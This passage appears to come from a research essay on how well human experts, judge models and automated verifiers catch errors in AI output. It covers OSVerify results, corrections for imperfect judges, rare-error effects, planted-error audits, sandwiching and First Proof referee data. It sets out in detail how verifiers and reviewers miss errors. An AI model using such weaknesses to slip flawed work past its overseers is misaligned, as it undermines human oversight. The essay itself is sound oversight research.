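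They first compared judging whole solutions with judging proposed errors, using *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For whole solutions, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors, where it had to rank serious errors above minor or imaginary ones.

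This supports the idea that confirming an error is easier than judging a whole solution, but the two numbers describe different tasks. The 0.90 covers only errors that the model had already proposed, so it doesn't measure how hard they are to find. The labels for those errors also came from another model, GPT-6 Astra, so 0.90 is too high if the two models tend to misjudge the same errors.

The rejection rates for complete solutions are more informative. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the researchers allowed at most 5% false rejections. "Voting" means judging the whole solution 16 times and counting the votes. For the last column, the researchers also trained the validator to recognise serious errors.

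| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

GPT-5 mini improved from 43% to 60% on the research problems. To illustrate such a gain, suppose 5% of attempts are correct. At the research-level rates in the table, the expert would read about 14 attempts for every correct one after voting, and about 9 after OSVerify without the extra training.

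Increasing the number of votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 did not close the gap, and the rejection rate on the research problems stayed at about 36%. Splitting solutions and checking the parts helped more than adding votes, though most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of splitting.

The objection still partly holds, because even the trained version accepted 38% of the wrong research-level solutions. Nie and colleagues explain that training the validator could not help on Hard2Verify because it can only confirm errors that the search has proposed, and it had already reached that limit.

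The research-level sample is also small, with 94 solutions to 20 problems. Only 35 of the solutions were correct, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one, and the true rate could plausibly be 10%. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they report results on, which inflates every method's results in the table. For the Putnam problems, they also ran a stricter test, setting the threshold on 100 other correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones. This is a good result, but people working in a field without reliable verifiers might struggle to find 100 solutions they know to be correct.

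Nie and colleagues then used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision. It also found a mistake in a number theory manuscript that human reviewers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that OSVerify can catch errors that are hard to find, but they don't show how many it misses.

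All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where one serious error invalidates a proof and specialists mostly agree on what counts as serious. An error in a policy analysis may only weaken it, and economists may disagree about how much. Splitting the work this way could still help, but the validator would have a harder job.

### Whether models agree with themselves

OSVerify usually has one model both propose errors and judge them, and many automated systems have a model review its own work. This makes sense only if the model applies roughly the same standards in both roles. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports 3,951 tests of this, covering ten models and 491 concepts. In each test, a model was asked to produce something with a stated property and then to judge whether the result had it.

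On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked to give a valid example of a concept, but only 0.58 when asked to give a right answer for a wrong reason. A disagreement means that the model made a mistake in at least one of its two roles, but it doesn't show which one.

A model's agreement with its own answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model can consistently approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig also looked at medical mistakes made by models and confirmed by doctors. The models that agreed with themselves more often repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, higher consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on that concept. The comparison covered ten models, none newer than 2025, which is too few to show that consistency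 is harmful.

### Which tasks the reply covers

Checking is most clearly easier than producing when one object settles the claim and a fixed rule can test that object, as with factors, counterexamples and long ciphers with rigid keys. A much weaker verifier is then enough, however capable the producer is. Long arguments are an intermediate case. People can often follow a proof they could not have found, and can confirm an error once somebody points it out, but they may never find the error themselves. With literature reviews, checking is easier mostly when the aim is to show that something is missing. With policy forecasts, it is hardly easier at all.

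People can make some tasks easier to check by asking the model for a certificate, meaning evidence that supports its answer. A mathematician can ask for a proof that a proof assistant can check, and a manager can ask for code that reproduces every figure in a report. This moves much of the work from the verifier to the model. But the manager still has to decide whether the analysis used the right data, because code can also reproduce a misleading figure.

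## What a verdict from an imperfect verifier is worth

Human experts and judge models make mistakes, but their verdicts are still useful evidence. How useful a verdict is depends on how often the verifier passes wrong outputs, how often it rejects correct ones, and what share of the outputs it checks are correct.

### From pass rate to accuracy

Let *a* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, α the verifier's false-rejection rate and β its false-pass rate. A correct output passes with probability 1 − α and a wrong one with probability β, so the overall pass rate *q* is

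*q* = *a*(1 − α) + (1 − *a*)β

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*q* − β) / (1 − α − β)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models, because researchers commonly report a judge's pass rate as if it were the evaluated model's accuracy.

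Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct outputs and passes 40% of wrong ones. It checks 1,000 outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time and 1,000 from a model that is right 99% of the time.

| | 90% model | 99% model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 810 | 891 |
| Wrong and passed | 40 | 4 |
| Correct but rejected | 90 | 99 |
| Wrong and rejected | 60 | 6 |
| **Total passed** | **850** | **895** |

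The 99% model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its pass rate is only 4.5 points higher. Any difference in accuracy is halved in the pass rate, because 1 − α − β is 0.5. The pass rate also understates both models' accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected pass rate is too high when accuracy is below β/(α + β), which is 80% here, and too low when accuracy is above it.

The correction recovers the true figures only if the researcher has the right error rates. If they think α is 8% when it is really 10%, the formula gives about 86.5% for the 90% model and 95.2% for the 99% model. If they think α is 12%, it gives 93.8% and an impossible 103%. A two-point error in α therefore moves the estimate by about four points, more than the difference between a 97% model and a perfect one.

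A mistake about β matters much less here, because a strong model produces few wrong outputs that the verifier could pass. With α at its true value, assuming any β between 0 and 60% would give an accuracy estimate between 98.3% and 99.4% for the 99% model.

Estimating α precisely takes a lot of data. To measure the 99% model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the researcher would have to test the verifier on roughly 13,500 outputs already known to be correct. Anyone who can reliably tell which outputs are correct could instead check a random sample of about 400 of the model's outputs and get the same precision. A cheap verifier can beat direct labelling when the verifier is good and the model's accuracy is middling, and Lee and colleagues work out when it does. But they treat human labels as the truth, which is hard to assume when the model is as good as the humans.

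An evaluator can measure a model's accuracy with a verifier that makes many more errors than the model, as in this example. But the evaluator has to know the verifier's false-rejection rate very precisely, and the better the model is, the more precisely they have to know it.

### What one verdict shows

People who use a single output care less about the average than about whether that output is right. Odds make this easiest to calculate. Before any check, the odds that an output from the 90% model is wrong are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies these odds by β/(1 − α), or 4/9, which lowers the chance that the output is wrong to 4.7%. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − β)/α, or 6, which raises the chance to 40%.

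With the 99% model, the chance that a rejected output is wrong is only 5.7%. Out of 1,000 outputs, discarding every rejected one would throw away 99 correct outputs along with 6 wrong ones, and 4 wrong ones would remain. An error is still about six times as likely after a rejection as before it, which justifies checking the output again but not discarding it.

### When most attempts are wrong

Even a very strong model will fail often on hard enough problems. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at open problems and only 1% are right. The same verifier will pass 9 of the 10 correct attempts and 396 of the 990 wrong ones, so about 98% of the attempts that pass are wrong. When the 99% model was answering ordinary questions, fewer than 1% of the answers that passed were wrong.

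Having a model retry until an answer passes doesn't make the pass any more trustworthy. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, ten independent attempts still have a 99% chance of producing at least one false pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that false passes limit the accuracy a model can reach by retrying, however much computing power it uses. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, they found that no number of retries would bring a weak model up to the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model's single attempt. Once they counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

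An expert can read the attempts that pass, if there are not too many. Nie and colleagues give a formula for how many the expert must read, on average, to reach one that is correct:

1 + (1 − *p*)β / (*p*(1 − α))

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of attempts that are correct before any checking. With *p* at 1% and the same verifier, the expert would read an average of 45 passed attempts to find a correct one, compared with 100 if the expert read attempts at random. Reducing the false-pass rate β from 40% to 10% would lower that to 12. Halving α would lower it only to about 43, though the verifier would also wrongly reject half as many correct attempts. So when correct answers are rare, the expert's remaining work depends largely on the false-pass rate, which hardly affected the estimate of a strong model's accuracy.

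The formula assumes the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the expert also rejects 10% of correct attempts and passes 10% of wrong ones, which would be impressive for research mathematics. Of every 45 attempts the expert reads, 44 are wrong and one is correct. On average, the expert would pass about 4.4 wrong attempts and 0.9 correct ones, so about five out of six apparent discoveries that passed both checks would be wrong.

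### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations treat the verifier's rates, α and β, as fixed. This is right only if its chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. If the verifier catches one model's errors more often than another's, or does worse on harder questions, a single pair of rates will not describe it.

Combining two verifiers also requires assuming that, among correct outputs and among wrong ones, a mistake by one verifier doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The five-in-six figure, for example, assumes that the expert does as well on wrong attempts that got past the verifier as on other wrong attempts. The ones that got past are probably more convincing than average, so the real proportion would be higher.

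*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the judge's error rates differ between models. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged their answers. The test has an answer key, so Fiedler could calculate that Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

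1 − α − β, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49. Gemma was actually ahead, so the correction made the error larger, and the interval excluded the true order.

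Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ranged from Gemma being 64 points worse to 53 points better. A more robust method, PPI++, starts from the model's accuracy on a sample with known answers and uses the judge only to refine that estimate. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for every model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

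This is good advice, but it requires people to label new outputs for every new model, which gives up much of the labor saved by using a judge. A shared correction can also misrank two models of similar accuracy, even when the judge's error rates on them are similar. On mathematics questions, J did not clearly differ between the two models and their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put the slightly better model 9 points behind.

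### Rare errors

A verifier's error rates can also change because errors in the output become rarer. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that this could make highly accurate AI output more expensive to check. The claim goes back to visual search experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in which people often missed targets that seldom appeared.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the usual workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six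 found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the usual workload.

If we treat a normal mammogram as a correct output and a cancer as an error, β rose from 12% to 30% when errors became rare. α fell from 27% to 20%, but that could have been chance. The two settings differed in other ways, since one was a clinic and the other an experiment. But radiologists would probably be more careful with patients they believed were real, which would have made the rise in β smaller.

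*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. The demand for evidence rose more when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, presumably because this reminded them how rare targets were. Smaller studies reported larger increases, which may mean that journals favoured striking results.

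How far this applies to checking AI outputs is uncertain. Looking for a tumour is different from looking for a false lemma, and people who review AI work often get no quick feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people become more willing to report a target as it gets rarer. A reviewer who gets no feedback might similarly start rejecting sound work over trivial faults as real errors become rarer.

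If reviewers behave like the radiologists, testing them on a balanced set of correct and wrong outputs will give misleading error rates. Suppose a reviewer tested on such a set rejects 27% of the correct outputs (α) and passes 12% of the wrong ones (β). The reviewer then checks outputs from a model that is 99% accurate. Because errors are now rare, the reviewer rejects only 20% of correct outputs and passes 30% of wrong ones, so 79.5% of all outputs pass. Applying the correction formula to that pass rate with the originally measured α and β gives an accuracy of 111%.

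Rarer errors still do less harm in total if the number of outputs stays the same. With 1,000 outputs, missing 12% of 500 errors lets 60 through, while missing 30% of 10 errors lets 3 through. Naito replies that the number of outputs will grow. If a regulator receives three times as many applications and the error rate halves, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always help either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but here most students tended to make the same mistake of calling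 cancerous cells healthy.

The researchers then ran an experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. The labellers got feedback on some of the images, and raising the share of cancerous cells among these from 20% to 50% made them miss fewer cancerous cells among the rest. People who check AI outputs might likewise miss fewer errors if they regularly practised on a set that contained many.

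### Planted errors

All of these corrections need estimates of α and β, and verifiers' confidence in their own verdicts may be a poor basis for those estimates. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective without any obvious failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

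A better method is to plant errors and count how many the verifier misses, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest that hospitals could do this routinely, and Naito suggests the same kind of audit, done periodically, for institutions that review AI-assisted submissions. Planting errors measures β, and mixing in outputs known to be correct allows the same test to measure α.

The planted errors have to be rare, or they will change the behaviour they are supposed to measure, and this makes the audit slow. Estimating a β of 40% to within ten points either way takes about 90 planted errors. If they make up 1% of the workload, the reviewer will have to check about 9,000 outputs.

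Recchia and colleagues planted errors in their FindTheFlaws datasets in several ways. For one set of science and mathematics problems, they had GPT-4 corrupt a correct solution and record where the error was, then reviewed the results by hand. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the right answer. For a set based on GPQA Diamond, a model drafted flawed solutions, and the researchers asked experts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The experts revised 165 of the drafts and left the other 33 unchanged.

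Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones. When someone changes one step of a sound argument, the later steps may still depend on the original version, and that mismatch can reveal the error. When a model makes a natural mistake, it will often write the later steps as if the false step were true, which leaves no mismatch. Whoever plants an error has to think of it first, so the set will lean towards mistakes that people already know to look for. If planted errors are easier to find, an audit that uses them will overstate how well the verifier finds natural ones.

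Test results can also understate a verifier's accuracy. Half of the programs in another FindTheFlaws set contain planted bugs, and the researchers chose bugs that GPT-4 had missed. A verifier similar to GPT-4 would do worse on these than on typical bugs.

Recchia and colleagues also collected natural errors by having specialists review, sentence by sentence, 452 arguments written by models. Of the 2,383 sentences in the surgical arguments, both reviewers objected to 598, and only one reviewer objected to another 479. Natural errors are the ones we care about, but a set like this contains only the errors that specialists found. If both specialists miss an error, the sentence is recorded as correct, and a verifier that catches the error appears to have made a false rejection.

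### Withheld solutions

Another approach is to use problems that somebody has solved without publishing the solution, as First Proof did. A model cannot have memorised the answer, so its attempts contain natural errors. The person who solved the problem can also judge those attempts better than most other people.

They may still have to judge a proof that takes a different route from their own, and knowing one solution helps less with that. There are also few such problems, and each is useful only until its solution comes out. Nie and colleagues ran a similar test by withholding known solutions from their verifiers, but their research-level set contained only 35 correct attempts. Even a verifier that passed all 35 could have a false-rejection rate of 8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct attempts with no false rejections. A two-point error in α is enough to hide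 the difference between two strong models, so sets of this size are more useful for comparing verifiers than for correcting a model's score.

These problems are also unrepresentative because humans have solved all of them. Verifiers' performance on them is weak evidence of how they do on problems that no human has solved, and more data would not fix this.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, can also measure a verifier's error rates. The verifier is weaker than the model, but experts or an answer key can still show which of the verifier's decisions were right. The gap between verifier and model is meant to resemble the one experts will face when models surpass them.

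In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and some of them saw the model's top two suggestions. This group adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If adopting a suggestion counts as a pass, α was 23% and β was 61%, so J was 0.16. By the odds rule above, knowing that someone adopted the suggestion would raise the odds that the model was right by only about a quarter.

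The suggestions helped on average, raising people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong, though the 5-point gain could have been chance. But people mostly followed the model, and these were questions where the designers of such a system would most want independent human judgement.

Sandwiching is weak because it relies on extrapolation. A non-expert checking an expert-level answer may lack basic knowledge, while an expert checking a superhuman answer has that knowledge but may be unable to follow a new idea. These two problems could produce very different false-pass rates, even if the gap between checker and model looks the same size on a test. Measuring how β changes as the gap widens would be more informative than a single estimate, but researchers would still have to guess β where no one can establish the truth.

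### Consistency checks

Researchers can sometimes show that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this into a method for evaluating models that are better than any human judge. The evaluator starts with a rule about how the true answers must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way, then searches for inputs on which the model breaks the rule.

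They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Even a beginner knows that rotating the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The researchers compared the program's evaluations of 200,000 such positions in different orientations, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a real game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put the chance at 0%.

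Stronger settings reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Giving the program eight times as much search cut their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. For the strongest version tested, deliberately looking for failures found up to nine times as many as picking positions at random.

The same approach can test a verifier. A researcher could submit a proof twice, the second time with the variables renamed. If the verifier passes one copy and rejects the other, one of the verdicts is wrong. If this happens with 20% of proofs, at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because a verifier that makes the same mistake on both copies will appear consistent.

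A model's answers can be perfectly consistent and still carry no information about what is correct. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would give a position the same evaluation after any rotation of the board, and would pass every consistency check that Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela.

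## How well human experts detect errors

Consistency checks can expose a mistake, but they can't show that a particular proof or diagnosis is right. People mostly rely on human experts for that. The third premise of the argument is that experts don't judge reliably at an affordable cost. Some of the best evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians collect research problems they have solved but not published, give them to AI systems, and have specialists referee the results.

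### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round that the organisers graded formally. The ten problems came from fields as different as computability theory and metric geometry. Each had a human proof of at most eight pages, which one specialist had refereed. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that academic teams had written to call publicly available models. One harness's answer to one problem was lost to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

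After several rounds of invitations, the organisers had three specialists for each problem. They sent every solution to two or three of them under an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that the referees did not know which system had written it. Referees could ask each other to clarify a piece of mathematics but had to reach their own judgment. They gave correctness the most weight and chose one of four grades:

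- *Essentially flawless* meant that any remaining disagreements were about style.
- *Minor revisions* meant a few errors that somebody could readily correct.
- *Major revisions* meant a flaw that would take significant work to fix.
- *Reject* meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass, which meant that a solution was either correct or easy to correct. Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to treat the revisions as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error or gap without anyone checking the correction. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however badly written it was.

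The editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (nine solutions) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Momus team reported that timeouts corrupted parts of its run, so its results probably understate what the system could do.

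In their summaries, the editors describe only two disagreements over a grade. One was over a ProofCouncil solution in computability theory, which one referee thought essentially flawless. The other referee asked for minor revisions, almost entirely because of unclear wording, and the editors settled on that grade.

The other disagreement, which was harder to settle, concerned ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about matroids, a type of combinatorial structure. ProofCouncil cited two works for a claim that the solution depended on, but the referees found that one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time considering how to prove it, but agreed that a proof would need substantial work. They debated whether to call for major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

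Neither disagreement was about whether the solution should pass. The referees also coped with unfamiliar arguments. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for the same problem used a result that holds *almost* everywhere as if it held everywhere. All three referees rejected this proof, although the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

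### What the referees' agreement is worth

Referees can agree with each other because they all missed the same error. First Proof had no planted errors, so nobody knows how many the referees missed. If one of the 17 passing solutions is wrong, and all 22 failures deserved to fail, the false-pass rate was 1 in 23, or about 4%. If three are wrong, it was 12%. Even these figures would overstate how well the referees detect errors, because at least five of the failing solutions included an explicit statement that they were partial or left a gap, so the referees could fail them without finding an error themselves.

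The referees also had advantages they would lack on an open problem. They could compare each solution with a human proof, and one of them appears to have been the author of the problem. Two of the rejected solutions tried to prove the opposite of the known answer, which is easy to spot for anyone who knows that answer. More than half of the solutions failed, so the referees had no reason to become complacent.

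Checking the solutions took the referees about 60 person-days over a two-day meeting at Harvard, or a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each. Bad writing slowed the checking. All three referees accepted the UCLA harness's proof in lattice theory, but one called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". In another of the harness's solutions, a referee queried an unclear step that turned out to follow from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

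So the second batch supports the premise about cost more than the premise about reliability. Specialists could reach stable verdicts on short proofs of already solved problems, but each verdict cost far more than producing the proof.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tests five AI systems on ten new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees again graded the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. This time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer got the same grade as one with a small mathematical error.

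The scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed 0.5 for correctness to count as correct (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*). A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or a partial result that the system labeled as partial scored zero (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). Some of the researchers on these two papers had built the UCLA harness for the second batch.

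First Proof (2026) introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.4, compared with 0 for a blank. Submitting a proof raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. Under the second batch's rules, submitting a hopeless proof did not lower a system's score, but two or three specialists still had to read it.

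ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven. Two other systems solved four and three, respectively. The last, Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

The penalty seems to have saved the referees some work. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left five problems blank, and at least three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. But a penalty helps only if the system can detect when its proof is likely to be wrong, and every solution that Humanize submitted contained major errors.

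GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, or less than $4 a problem, under a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost in June. But thirty referees met for two days to grade at most 45 solutions, so each solution still took at least 1.3 days of expert work.

Experts passed 17 of 39 attempts in June and 23 of 50 in October, but pooling these results would mix different standards. In June a solution could pass with a mathematical error if it was easy to fix, while in October it had to reach a required average score. ProofCouncil passed a June probability problem with an answer that covered only some of the cases, as did the human solution, whereas in October results presented as partial scored nothing. The problems, the permitted length of the human proofs and most of the systems also changed.

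Even comparing one system's results across batches takes some care. According to First Proof's press release, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than before. By the editors' verdicts, it passed six in June, so its nine in the later batch is an increase of three. The release presumably also credits it with the June problem on which OpenAI's servers failed, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved.

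### Errors that people missed

The results are much less encouraging in studies where the researchers know where the errors are.

*Looks Fine to Me* studied 36 people working with a coding agent. The agent's code had a hidden defect in 71 cases with usable results, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it and gave a confidence rating, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was about 4 whether or not they had fixed the defect, so asking them how sure they were would have been little help in finding the bad code.

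One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have revealed this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five, they produced such evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so the main problem was choosing what to check.

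Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Rates varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so any single detection rate is hard to apply to other work.

Participants also improved after they saw how their first three solutions had done, from fixing 28% of the defects to fixing 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but learning that plausible code had been wrong probably helped. The effect of seeing a failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had six people, so this is only suggestive.

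These participants were mostly not expert programmers, and they spent minutes on each task. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people closer to the role of a verifier. They recruited 12 raters with teaching experience to score teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored the videos alone, then saw a judge model's scores and reasons and recorded how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the model could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.

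The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. In the terms of the last section, β was 56% and α was 10%. A rater's agreement would therefore lower the odds that a score was wrong by less than 40%. The raters caught bigger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were four points off.

Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that a rater could not have verified from the video, so the raters might do worse on natural errors. On the other hand, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, so some of the missed errors may have looked like reasonable opinions. Before the raters saw the model's scores, their own scores agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's α was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also relied on one person, who could see the model's comments, to decide which scores were right.

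The narration of one video wrongly placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, by which point the cell has already copied its DNA. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when working alone, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. More raters with the same gap in their knowledge would not have helped. If each rater had an independent 50% chance of catching such an error, all 12 would miss it only about once in 4,000 times.

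Results in medicine are even worse. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reviews a September 2026 study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians checked medical information written by GPT-4o during simulated patient encounters. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the model's fabrications, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

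A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 tested physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who saw error-prone recommendations from a model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. Neither the training nor access to standard medical resources changed how strongly the wrong recommendations swayed them. The 14-point gap measures how much the physicians' accuracy fell, not their false-pass rate. If only some of the recommendations were wrong, the physicians must have followed the wrong ones more often than the gap suggests.

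Ashoo cautions that neither study shows that physicians can't check a model's reasoning, and that results for junior clinicians may not apply to experienced ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models may fabricate less often or less obviously.

First Proof's referees may well be better at detecting errors than any of these groups. The organisers chose them for their knowledge of each problem, told them to concentrate on correctness, and gave them two days. But expertise isn't enough by itself, since the PhD-level specialists who labelled claims for Huang and colleagues also missed many planted errors while reporting high confidence. The time available is probably at least as important as expertise. In the coding study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on the ones they missed.

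Physicians have little extra time for checking a model's output. Ashoo points out that checking a recommendation can require reading the cited studies, interpreting them, weighing the evidence against them and deciding whether they apply to the patient. A physician who does all of this saves little work by using the model.

### 372 results at once

First Proof needed 30 referees for ten problems, while OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covered 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions in special cases for another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, although nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Roughly 216 results had no such proof and depended on human readers to check them.

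At First Proof's rate of a day and a half each, checking those 216 results would take 324 days of expert work, or about 11 days for 30 referees. The work would actually take much longer, because many of the papers are long and there is usually no human proof to compare them with. If each result took ten times as long, 30 referees would need about five months of full-time work. Mathematicians could manage that once, but Leech and colleagues report that the model used about three hours of ordinary computing on each result, so another release of the same size could easily arrive before the referees had finished. The referees would also have to be specialists in the right subfields, who are harder to find than mathematicians in general.

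Some of the results also depend on each other. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that had been open for decades. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed at the time, so a referee could check the whole proof, find no errors, and still not know whether the theorem is true.

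Checking a sample would take much less work. Suppose experts spent a week on each of 40 results, chosen at random from the 216, and found 36 correct. They could then estimate that about 90% of the 216 were correct, give or take roughly eight points, with less than one person's working year of effort. That is a manageable amount of work, so the third premise looks too strong as a claim about *measuring* how often a model is right. The experts' mistakes would still affect the estimate. A mathematician also couldn't use it to decide which of the other 176 results to trust, and for that purpose the premise looks right.

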